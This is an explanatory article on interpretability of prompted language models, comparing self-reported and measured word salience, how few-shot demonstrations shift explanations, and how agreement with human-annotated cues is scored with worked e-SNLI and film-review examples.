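# Few-shot and zero-shot prompting and the stability of word salience as an explanation of language models

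## Salient words, annotated cues and examples in the prompt

A large language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation. To use one as a classifier, a person puts an instruction and the text to be judged in the prompt, and the model returns a label, such as polite or impolite, or true or false. The person can ask the model which words mattered to the label, or compute independently how much each word counted. Both methods produce a set of words, often with scores, that many readers take as an explanation of the output. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt can change these words, even when the text being classified stays the same. It can also change how much they overlap with the words that human annotators marked for the same label.

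One pair of sentences in the e-SNLI dataset has the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and the hypothesis "There are ten children playing." A user asks a model whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The model answers "contradiction". When the user asks for the most important words, it lists "children" and "playing". The user then pastes three solved pairs above the same two sentences and repeats both requests. The model again answers "contradiction", but now it lists "Five" and "ten".

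The first of these two lists is real and the second is an illustration. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked several models for the important words in this pair. Llama-3-8B returned "children" and "playing", and GPT-4 Turbo returned "children" and "ten". The researchers supplied the correct label in the prompt, so these are words for a given label, which may not be the one the model would have chosen. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) provides a real before-and-after comparison for explanations in full sentences, using an e-SNLI item about a man who leans against a pay phone reading a paper. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma2-9B's explanation was that leaning implies standing and that reading a paper suggests holding it. With examples, the explanation was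 only that the paper could be a newspaper. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so chance is unlikely to have caused the difference.

Anyone who reads the list as the reason for the answer now has two reasons for the same answer about the same text. In the case of the children, the second list looks much better because the numbers are what clash, but that is not evidence about the model. The examples may have changed how the model arrives at the label, in which case both lists could be accurate. Or the model may have arrived at the label the same way both times and the examples changed only the words it lists when asked, in which case at least one list is wrong. We cannot tell from the lists alone which of these happened.

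*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on explanations that models generate for their own outputs, argues that such explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection because they come from the same process as the prediction, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also influence the decision. How much these problems matter depends on who reads the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model got there. They argue that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case.

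### Salience and the parts of a prompt

Feature salience is how much each word or other input feature counts towards a model's output. Salience is self-reported when the model lists or scores the words on request, and measured when someone computes the scores from outside, for example by removing words and watching how the output changes. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, illustrate the idea with two camera records, for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750. The question is whether the records describe the same product, and the answer is no. A salience explanation might give "D850" a score of 0.8, "D750" a score of 0.6 and "Full-frame" a score of 0.1. A feature can also be larger than a word, so the whole "Model" field could receive a single score. A list of words without scores is a cruder explanation, because it shows only whether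 each word is included.

The query text is the text the model has to judge, not the instructions and examples around it. In the camera and e-SNLI cases, the explanation covers only the query text, although the output depends on the whole prompt. If a worked example changed the answer, no word from that example would appear in the list.

A zero-shot prompt contains instructions and the query text but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also contains a small number of worked examples, called demonstrations, though *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to prompts with 100, 200 or 300 of them. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the ordinary practice as starting with instructions alone and adding demonstrations when that fails. According to *A Cross-Domain Evaluation*, demonstrations convey both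 the expected behaviour on the task and the structure of the output. For salience, the structure can matter as much as the behaviour, because a word list is itself structured output.

### Demonstrations with and without marked words

A label-only demonstration shows a text and its label, and a cue-marked demonstration adds the words that support the label. For example, in one e-SNLI pair an adult "holds a stick" in the premise and walks away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The label-only version gives the two sentences and the word "contradiction", to which the cue-marked version might add a line with "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed".

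de Langis and Kang (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, asked GPT-3 to classify short texts as polite or impolite. One text begins "Thank you for your kind comment" and goes on to ask for a suggestion, and the line below it lists the important words, "thank you, suggestion". Their baseline prompts omit that line. In the prompt they print, the query text itself has such a line, so the model received marked words for the text it had to judge. The experiment tested whether supplying these words helps with the label, and did not ask the model to pick words of its own. Teofili and colleagues included more in each demonstration. Their few-shot prompt has ten solved record pairs, five matching and five not, each with salience scores and an edited version of the records meant to flip the answer.

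The difference matters because a cue-marked demonstration shows roughly how many words to list, whether to prefer single words or phrases, and what sort of word the annotators favoured. A model can reproduce that pattern for the query text without changing how it arrives at the label. Label-only demonstrations contain no list to copy, so if a model's words move closer to the annotators' words after them, the cause must be something other than copying a list. A finding that few-shot prompting improved a model's explanations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of demonstration the prompt contained.

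### Agreement, faithfulness and stability

People ask at least three things of a list of salient words, and discussions often run them together.

- Cue agreement: does the list match the words that people marked?
- Faithfulness: does it reflect what produced the output?
- Stability: does it stay the same when something that should not matter changes?

A toy program shows that an explanation can be stable and agree with the annotators without being faithful. Suppose the program outputs "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains the word "There", and uses no other information. It gives the correct label for the pair about the children. An explainer that prints "Five, ten" every time would agree perfectly with the annotators and never change, yet deleting both numbers would not affect the label. An explainer that always prints "There" would be faithful and just as stable, but its agreement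 with the annotators would be zero. Similar shortcuts exist in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, where a model that receives only the hypothesis can get 67% of the labels right, partly because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions.

Agreement can also stay the same when a model's list of salient words is unstable. Suppose the annotated cues are "Five" and "ten", and the model lists "children, ten" with its demonstrations in one order and "Five, children" with them in another. Each list contains one of the two cues, so the agreement score is the same, even though the cue is different.

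The remaining combination is a list that is faithful but unstable. Suppose a model's label depends on "ten" when the last demonstration contains a number, and on "There" otherwise. When shuffling the demonstrations changes which word the label depends on, an accurate list has to change too. The instability is in the model, so a more stable list would be less faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Cue agreement is the usual proxy for plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful.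 In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model works. Conversely, a faithful explanation may look bad, and Teofili and colleagues point out that when a prediction is wrong, a faithful explanation can show why the model erred.

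Stability is more closely tied to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under that assumption, an explanation method that yields different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. A few such cases can disprove faithfulness, but no practical number of stable explanations can prove it. The disproof also depends on the assumption, which the model that switches between "ten" and "There" violates.

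Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, turned the idea into a test for the small trained classifiers of the time. They replaced up to *k* words of a text with synonyms, kept only the variants that changed the model's output score by no more than a threshold τ, and searched among these for the one that most changed the ranking of words by importance. The stability score is the rank correlation between the original ranking and the changed one, so a high score means that even the most disruptive variant they found left the ranking largely intact.

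There are more things to vary when testing the stability of salience in a prompted model. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) repeats the same query and counts how many positions in the ranked list of features change. Reordering the same demonstrations is also a fair test, because their order carries no information about the query text. Adding demonstrations to a zero-shot prompt is harder to interpret, because they carry information about the task and the list may legitimately change in response.

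### Where annotated cues come from

Annotated cues, also called human rationales or highlights, are the words or spans that human annotators marked as evidence for a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found that instructions for highlighting vary. Some annotators are asked to mark words that justify the label, others to mark words that are essential, useful or relevant, and the wording affects what they mark.

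Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) created *e-SNLI* by recruiting 6,325 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to annotate the roughly 570,000 labelled sentence pairs of SNLI. Workers saw the premise, hypothesis and label, highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, and then wrote an explanation using them. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment pairs and at least one in each sentence for contradictions. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Each training pair has one annotation, and each validation and test pair has three.

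"Five" and "ten" fit the rule for contradictions exactly, one word from each sentence. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to concentrate on the non-obvious elements and to skip parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats, such as "children" and "playing". Llama-3-8B listed the words that annotators were encouraged to skip, but its prompt asked for the words most relevant to the relationship between the sentences and contained no such guidance. Differences in instructions may explain some of the mismatch between a model's list and the annotated cues, regardless of how the model reasons.

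The e-SNLI cues have known gaps. Annotators only had to highlight one correct piece of evidence for contradictions and neutral pairs, so a model that lists all the relevant words can score lower for being thorough. The cues are also sparse. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) reports that 18% of words are highlighted. Wiegreffe and Marasović object most to the neutral pairs, where highlighting was only a step towards the written explanation. In their view, only the written explanation justifies the label for these pairs. They advise against scoring models on highlights that are not enough to indicate the label.

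To build Hummingbird, a dataset about style, Hayati, Kang and Ungar (2021), in *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?*, chose 500 texts from existing collections on politeness, sentiment, offensiveness and emotion, favouring texts that trained classifiers had scored as strong examples of a style. They hired 622 crowd workers in the United States, who first decided whether a text was, say, polite or angry, and then highlighted the words that had made them think so. The workers were therefore marking cues for their own judgements, whereas e-SNLI workers were justifying a label that someone else had assigned.

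Three workers handled each combination of text and style, and Hayati and colleagues averaged their marks into a score for each word:

H(w) = (h₁(w) + h₂(w) + h₃(w)) / 3

Each *h* is 1 if that worker took the word as a positive cue (for politeness, a sign of being polite), −1 if they took it as a negative cue (a sign of being impolite) and 0 otherwise. If two workers highlight "thank" as polite and the third does not mark it, the word scores two thirds. Such disagreements are common. The workers' agreement averaged 73.2% on whether a text had a given style, but 27.7% on which words signalled it. A model's list can therefore match one annotator closely and still differ greatly from the average of all three.

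## Ways of reading salience from a prompted model

Annotated cues are compared with the model's own salient words, which depend on the method used to find them. Two methods can pick different words for the same text and label. The easiest method is to ask the model which words mattered. Other methods estimate how much each word moved the output, either by changing the input or by reading values inside the model, such as gradients and attention weights. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can question it and delete words from the input. Gradients and attention weights require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used with models that a company offers only through an interface.

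### Asking the model

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) tried four ways of asking ChatGPT for a sentiment label and the salient words in sentences from film reviews. They asked for the label either before or after the words, and for either a score for every word or a list of about one word in five. The scores ran from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), to three decimal places. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else.

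Words listed before the label can influence it, because they are part of the text from which the model produces it, while words listed after the label cannot have influenced it and may be a justification composed afterwards. Requesting an explanation also changed some of ChatGPT's labels and made them less accurate. It labelled 92 of 100 sentences correctly when the prompt requested only a label, 88 when word scores followed the label, and 85 when they came before it. With short lists of words instead of scores, the corresponding figures were 83 and 80.

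Self-report takes only one call to the model, but the list need not reflect how the model arrived at the label.

### Removing words

Occlusion measures what happens when a word is missing. If *f*(x) is the model's score for a label on text x, the salience of word w is

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

Suppose a model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 for the pair about five and ten children, 0.30 when "ten" is removed, and 0.88 when "playing" is removed. The scores are then 0.60 for "ten" and 0.02 for "playing". A negative score would mean that removing the word raised the label's probability. Scoring a text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs of the model. If the interface returns no probabilities, *f* must be a cruder measure, such as a confidence estimate that the model generates as text.

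Deleting a word may leave the text odd or ungrammatical, which may cause some of the drop. Several researchers have therefore changed the deletion step. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the token (a word or piece of a word) in place and blocks the model's attention to it, so the other tokens keep their positions. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the token's position but leaves open which token fills it.

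In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) delete words or replace them with synonyms and related words, and count how often the answer changes. They tested the method on 20 short instructions with an obvious key word, such as "Print the digits 123". With GPT-4o mini, it ranked the key word first in 90% of them. LIME, which deletes words at random, did so in 60%, and ranked "Print" first in the example above. The test covered only instructions, though, and a query text rarely has one word that settles the answer.

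Removing one word at a time also gives misleading scores to words that work together. "Five" and "ten" clash only as a pair. If deleting either one removes the whole effect, each word is scored as causing all of it, and the scores add up to twice the effect. In a review that calls a film both "dull" and "boring", either word alone may be enough for a negative label. Deleting just one would then change nothing, so both would score zero.

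LIME deals with this by deleting many random subsets of words and recording the model's output each time. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which words are present, and each word's coefficient is its score. The standard software uses 5,000 altered texts per explanation. Huang and colleagues reduced this to ten per token, or an average of 183 per explanation, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes.

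Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For a set X of words, the score of word w is

φ(w) = Σ [ |S|! (|X| − |S| − 1)! / |X|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {w}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The formula takes a weighted average of the changes in output when w is added to each subset. "Five" and "ten" would each receive half of the effect, as would "dull" and "boring". Twenty words already have over a million subsets, so practical versions sample or restrict them. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) replaced a Shapley-based comparison, which handled about 100 samples, with one based on LIME, which could cover tens of thousands.

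*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines whether the guarantees of Shapley values hold when a language model samples its output at random. Normally the scores add up to the difference between the output for the full text and the output for an empty one. With random sampling, the model can return a different output each time it is given the same subset of the text, so the scores may not add up to that difference. Storing the first output for each subset and reusing it restores the guarantee, although the stored output is still a single random draw.

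### ChatGPT's word scores against occlusion and LIME

In 2023 Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's self-reported scores with occlusion and LIME on the same 100 sentences. Their faithfulness tests deleted the words an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the output changed. When ChatGPT gave its label first, deleting the top words lowered its confidence by an average of 0.27 for both self-report and LIME, and by 0.20 for occlusion. No method was best on every test, but the three differed greatly in which words they marked as important.

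ChatGPT's self-reported scores were too coarse to support the conclusion that self-report was as good as LIME and required much less computation. A sentence had 18.2 words on average, but ChatGPT used only 5.69 distinct values per sentence when it gave the label first and 2.72 when it gave the scores first. Many words tied, so the researchers had to choose at random which tied words to delete.

The measured scores had the same problem, because ChatGPT's interface did not return probabilities and Huang and colleagues used its stated confidence as *f*, which also came in round numbers. Occlusion gave exactly zero to 54.5% of words in the label-first version and to 82.6% in the scores-first version. In one example, the researchers deleted words one after another from a review that called a film one of the greatest "family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever". The confidence stayed at 0.90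 without "ever", dropped to 0.80 without "greatest", and was still 0.80 when only "One of the , movies ." remained. It fell to 0.50 when they then deleted "One". Because the confidence so often stayed the same when words were deleted, similar test results may mean only that the tests could not separate good explanations from bad ones.

Huang and colleagues tried to get finer scores by adding demonstrations with word scores such as 0.825 and −0.859. ChatGPT's scores became less round, but it copied them from the demonstrations. "Great" scored 0.825 in a demonstration and again in the query text. "The" scored 0.033 in the same demonstration, and ChatGPT gave 0.033 to 15 of the 25 tokens in the query text, including "absolute" and "top". The researchers returned to zero-shot prompts because they wanted scores that reflected the model's own reasoning.

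Later models do better at related tasks, though these don't involve scoring individual words. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a fine-tuned GPT-4o made choices on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and reported how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.46 with weights estimated from its choices, and at 0.71 after the model was trained to make such reports. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that the explanations of 18 recent models helped to predict their answers to related questions, although 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

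### Gradients and attention weights

Inside the model each token is a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The gradient of the label's probability *p* with respect to an embedding describes how *p* would respond to a tiny change in each of those numbers. Ye and colleagues compare three ways of turning the gradient gᵢ for token i, with embedding eᵢ, into a single score:

- Gradient norm: add up the absolute values of the numbers in gᵢ.
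- Input×Gradient: multiply gᵢ and eᵢ number by number and add up the results.
- Integrated gradients: (eᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(e − b)) dα, where b is a baseline input, often all zeros.

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the embedding is (0.5, 3), the L1 gradient norm is 3 and Input×Gradient is 1 − 3 = −2. The gradient norm measures only how sensitive the output is to the token. Input×Gradient also has a sign, which should indicate whether the token counts for or against the label.

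Both measure the effect of tiny changes around the actual text, so they can be close to zero for every word when the model is almost certain of the label. Integrated gradients avoids this by moving from the baseline to the real input in small steps and accumulating gradients on the way. In theory, the scores add up to the difference in output between the real input and the baseline. However, the intermediate inputs do not correspond to any text, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. In practice, the scores can also fail to add up correctly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found the sum unreliable on OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many sub-networks, because the routing changed along the path. Holding the routing fixed reduced the error substantially.

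A word's salience score can also depend on its position in the input. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), most of the words that gradient norm and Input×Gradient ranked highest were near the beginning or end of the input. Demonstrations usually go before the query text, so adding them moves the query away from the beginning. That move alone may cause some of the change in the query's salience scores.

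Attention weights are the easiest internal numbers to read. At each step, each of the model's attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. A salience score averages these weights over heads and layers at the point where the model produces the label. But much of the weight goes to tokens that carry little information. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies one such pattern. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A ranking by raw attention would therefore put that token first regardless of what the text was about.

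| Method | Needs internals? | Runs for a text of *n* words | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | No | 1 | Words, or stated scores |
| Occlusion | No | *n* + 1 | Signed scores |
| LIME | No | Hundreds to thousands | Signed scores |
| Exact Shapley values | No | 2ⁿ | Signed scores |
| Gradient norm | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass | Unsigned scores |
| Input×Gradient | Yes | 1, plus a backward pass | Signed scores |
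| Integrated gradients | Yes | 1 per step, each with a backward pass | Signed scores |
| Attention weights | Yes | 1 | Unsigned scores |

### What demonstrations do to a word's score

With D for the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, occlusion becomes

a(w | D) = f(D, x) − f(D, x without w)

A word's salience score can change with the demonstrations in the prompt, even without measurement error. Huang and colleagues treat a model with a different prompt as a different model. A fair comparison between self-reported and measured salience therefore requires every run with a deleted word to keep the prompt that produced the self-report, including its demonstrations.

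Another change comes purely from arithmetic. Many tools divide each score by the total for the whole prompt to express it as a percentage. In a hypothetical zero-shot prompt, the instructions have a total raw score of 0.40, "ten" has 0.30, "Five" has 0.20, "children" has 0.10 and the other words have zero, for a total of 1.00. A few-shot version adds three demonstrations with a combined raw score of 1.00 and leaves everything else unchanged.

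| Part of the prompt | Raw score | Share of zero-shot prompt | Share of few-shot prompt | Share within query text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ten" | 0.30 | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| "Five" | 0.20 | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| "children" | 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 17% |
| Instructions | 0.40 | 40% | 20% | – |
| Demonstrations | 1.00 | – | 50% | – |

Every word in the query text has lost half its share, although its effect on the label is the same. A researcher who counts a word as salient if its share is at least 20% would find two salient words with the zero-shot prompt and none with the few-shot prompt. Dividing by the total for the query text alone avoids this problem and gives the last column for both prompts. If those shares change after someone adds demonstrations, the relative salience of the words has changed.

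Signed scores need care because positive and negative values can cancel and leave a total near zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero before dividing, then compares each share with 1/*k*, the share each of *k* units would get if all counted equally. Absolute values are another option if words that count against the label matter too. The query text's share of the whole prompt, here 60% and then 30%, is also worth reporting separately, since a large fall could mean the model now relies more on the demonstrations.

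With attention, the division is part of the model. The weights must add up to 1, so more tokens leave less for each. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must spread out as the number of items grows, provided the scores behind the weights stay within fixed bounds. *LaPA²* (2025) approximates a passage's share of attention as its length divided by the total length, assuming no position is favoured. A query text of 20 tokens would then get 20% of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens and 4% in a prompt of 500. In the paper's measurements, attention to a fixed passage at the start of the input fell in roughly this way as the model generated more text.

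For Shapley values and integrated gradients, it is better to restrict the calculation from the start than to rescale the results. Both methods normally vary the whole input, so the demonstrations would be partly missing during much of the calculation. Nguyen recommends stating which tokens can receive a score and holding the others at their actual values. *DeltaTrace* (2026) does this by masking only the tokens chosen for explanation, and their signed scores add up to the total change in output.

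Nguyen's main example is a translation of "The dog is black" into French. When every token can receive a score, the words the model has already written, "Le chien est", get most of the score for "noir". When those words are held fixed, "black" scores highest. In tests on 120 questions, the model's earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. The same problem arises when a classifier lists its important words before the label, because the list can then receive some of the score that would otherwise go to the query text.

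### Finding the one demonstration that matters

Ye and colleagues tested whether salience methods can find the demonstration that a model needed. In one of their tasks, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. A single demonstration, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model then has to continue "i" correctly, as "iii". A method passes if it gives this demonstration the highest score of the ten in the prompt or, more leniently, one of the two highest. Random guessing would pass 10% or 20% of the time, respectively.

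Ye and colleagues used five tasks of this kind and a simpler one that required only looking up a pair in the prompt. They fine-tuned six models on the tasks and counted only correct answers. The models came from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families and had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For the gradient methods, they added up the scores of all the tokens in a demonstration. For erasure, their form of occlusion, they removed each demonstration in full.

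Erasure did best overall, which is unsurprising because the tasks were meant to be unsolvable without the key demonstration. Gradient norm was usually second. Input×Gradient was no better than gradient norm, and integrated gradients was the weakest gradient method on all six tasks. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because a prompt halfway between the baseline and the real one may no longer define the same task. Attention weights generally did poorly, as did every method on three of the tasks.

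Even erasure often missed the key demonstration. In another task, the rule was to pick either the letter at a certain position or the odd one out. Without the key demonstration, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98% of the questions correctly when the position rule was right and 0.5% when the other rule was, so it had a strong default. When the default was correct, removing the key demonstration changed little, and erasure ranked it first only 56% of the time. On the letter-adding task the default was weaker, and erasure succeeded 92% of the time. This is the same problem as with "dull" and "boring", except that the second sufficient cause was the model's default, which could not appear in any list of words from the prompt.

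Gradient methods worked less well on larger models. Asking the model which demonstration had helped most worked better as models grew, most clearly on the lookup task and the task about positions. On Gemma-2-2B, gradient methods held up or improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 100, while the model's own answers got steadily worse. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote out its reasoning first, all the measured methods did worse. Gradient norm ranked the key demonstration in its top two 38% of the time, and erasure did so 17% of the time. Erasure gave 82% of its total score to the reasoning text.

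These results are about whole demonstrations, and a method that fails on those may still rank the words of a query text well. *DETAIL* (2024) reports a similar failure. Using integrated gradients or LIME to choose which 10 of 20 demonstrations to remove worked about as well as choosing at random. The paper attributes this to both methods having been designed for single tokens.

### Salience from predictions alone

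For a model behind an interface, the measured methods so far leave only repeated deletion, at a price per call. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid the extra calls by learning from labels that the model has already produced. They collect the model's labels for many texts and fit a simple formula that predicts the label C(x) from any subset J of the words:

C(x) ≈ F( Σ f(xⱼ) + G ), summed over the words j in J

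G is the guess before any word is known, F turns the sum into a probability, and f(xⱼ) is the score of word j. For text, xⱼ is an embedding from a separate, freely available model such as BERT, and f is a linear function shared by all words. The procedure hides words at random during fitting, so each score must be useful even when other words are missing.

Once the fit is done, each new explanation takes almost no time. In an experiment run on a laptop with 101 Indian court cases, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP, the standard software for approximating Shapley values, averaged 1,320 seconds per case.

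Rawal and colleagues also checked the scores against human annotations. Their measure is roughly the chance that a passage the annotators marked ranks above one they did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Rule of Thumb scored 0.72 on film reviews that GPT-4.1-nano had labelled with a zero-shot prompt. On the court cases it scored 0.77, against 0.74 for SHAP, 0.65 for integrated gradients and 0.62 for LIME. The classifier for the court cases was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller model that takes no instructions, so the comparison with other methods does not come from a prompted model.

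Rule of Thumb scores measure how well a word predicts the output, whereas occlusion measures how the output changes when the word is deleted. The toy program, for example, looks only for "There". If "There" and "are" always appear together in a collection, deleting "are" would never change the label, but "are" predicts it perfectly and could receive part of the credit. Because Rule of Thumb uses a single formula for the whole collection, it may also favour words that usually go with a label, which are often the words people mark, even if the label of a particular text depended on something else.

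The formula describes the model under one prompt, so to compare zero-shot and few-shot salience this way, a researcher would have to label the whole collection once with each prompt and fit a separate formula to each set of labels.

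## Scoring agreement with annotated cues

To score cue agreement, researchers compare the model's list of salient words with the words annotators marked. Most of the usual scores change when the list gets longer or shorter, even if it contains the same annotated words. Demonstrations can change the length of the list, so adding them can raise the score without improving the choice of words.

Suppose a model labels this 12-word film review as negative: "This slow and dull film wastes a fine cast on weak jokes." Annotators have marked three words, "slow", "dull" and "weak". With a zero-shot prompt, the model lists six words in order of importance: "dull", "slow", "film", "wastes", "cast" and "jokes". With a few-shot prompt, it lists only "dull", "slow" and "wastes". Each list has two hits, meaning words that the annotators also marked.

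### Precision, recall, F1 and Jaccard overlap

Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotators marked. Recall is the share of the annotated words that the model listed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For a list of *k* words, *m* annotated words and *h* hits, it comes to

F1 = 2h / (k + m)

Jaccard overlap divides the hits by the number of different words in the two sets together:

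J = h / (k + m − h)

| | Zero-shot list | Few-shot list |
|---|---|---|
| Words listed | 6 | 3 |
| Hits | 2 | 2 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Average F1 of random lists of this length | 0.33 | 0.25 |

For a single text, J = F1 / (2 − F1), so F1 and Jaccard overlap always put two lists in the same order.

Some researchers report only precision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to edit a text just enough to change their own label for it, then measured what share of the edits fell inside the annotated cues. They left out recall because it would have favoured larger edits. For word lists, precision alone is a poor measure, since a list containing only one annotated cue, such as "dull", would get a perfect score.

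Phrases need a further rule. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven datasets with annotated cues into a common format and proposed shared scores for them. One of these scores counts two spans of text as a match only if their overlap divided by their union is above 0.5. If annotators marked "weak jokes" and the model listed "jokes", the result is exactly 0.5, so the spans don't match. A model that lists single words can therefore do badly on this score when annotators marked phrases.

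### Chance level

Even a random list usually contains some annotated words. In a text of *n* words, a random list of *k* words has km/n hits on average, so its average F1 is

2km / (n(k + m))

Six words chosen at random from the review would score an average F1 of 0.33, and three would score 0.25. A list of all 12 words would score 0.40, nearly as much as the model's zero-shot list, although it doesn't single out any word. The chance level also depends on how much of the text the annotators marked, which makes raw F1 scores hard to compare across datasets.

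Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. It counts the words on which the model and the annotators agree, including the words that both left out, and compares this with the number expected if each side had picked the same number of words at random:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The zero-shot list agrees with the annotators on 7 of the 12 words (two that both picked and five that neither did). Chance would give 6, so kappa is (7 − 6) / (12 − 6) = 0.17. The few-shot list agrees on 10 words where chance would give 7.5, so its kappa is 0.56.

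For a single text, kappa equals (F1 − c) / (1 − c), where *c* is the average F1 of random lists of the same length. This rescales F1 so that random choice scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, preferred kappa because F1 does not correct for chance and tends to be higher when people mark close to half of the words.

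### List length

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of list length. In the review, the few-shot list has a larger lead on kappa than on F1. The comparison is fairer if the zero-shot list is cut to its top three words, "dull", "slow" and "film". It then has two hits out of three, like the few-shot list, and the gap disappears. The demonstrations changed how many words the model listed, but the two annotated words were already at the top of the zero-shot list.

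Shortening the list only works if the words are in order of importance. Keeping three of the six words at random would leave one hit on average, for an F1 of 0.33. The prompt should therefore ask for a ranked list, or for the same number of words with and without demonstrations. A cue-marked demonstration shows the model how many words to list, so a comparison with a zero-shot prompt that sets no number partly measures the difference in list length.

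Methods that score every word are easier to control. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) takes as many of the top-scoring words as the annotators marked in that text. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but the number of marked words would be unknown for a new text.

The number of top-scoring words compared can also affect which method appears best. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) compared six ways of measuring salience in a small classifier, DistilBERT fine-tuned on e-SNLI. The sentence pairs averaged 21 tokens, of which annotators had marked about four. Agreement with the annotators generally rose with the number of top-scoring words included. On short lists, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both alter the input, agreed best with the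 annotators. Gradient methods needed longer lists to reach similar agreement.

Kamp and colleagues also let the number of selected words vary by method, without using the number people had marked. They kept a word only if it scored above both of its neighbours and above the average for the text. On average, SHAP selected 4.5 words and integrated gradients selected 7.3.

### Disagreement among annotators

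The three annotated words in the review could be the majority choice of three people:

- Ana marked "slow", "dull", "weak" and "jokes".
- Ben marked "slow", "dull", "wastes" and "cast".
- Cara marked "slow", "dull" and "weak".

If the reference instead includes every word that anyone marked, it has six words. The zero-shot list contains five of them and scores an F1 of 0.83, while the few-shot list contains three and scores 0.67. The zero-shot list is now ahead on both F1 and kappa, with a kappa of 0.67 against 0.50. Whether the demonstrations helped depends on how the researcher combined the annotators' marks.

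Disagreement among the annotators also limits how high a score can reasonably go. No list can score 1 against all three of Ana, Ben and Cara because their lists differ. Their lists have an average F1 of 0.64 with one another. The few-shot list averages 0.70 with the three of them, so it agrees with these annotators about as well as they agree among themselves.

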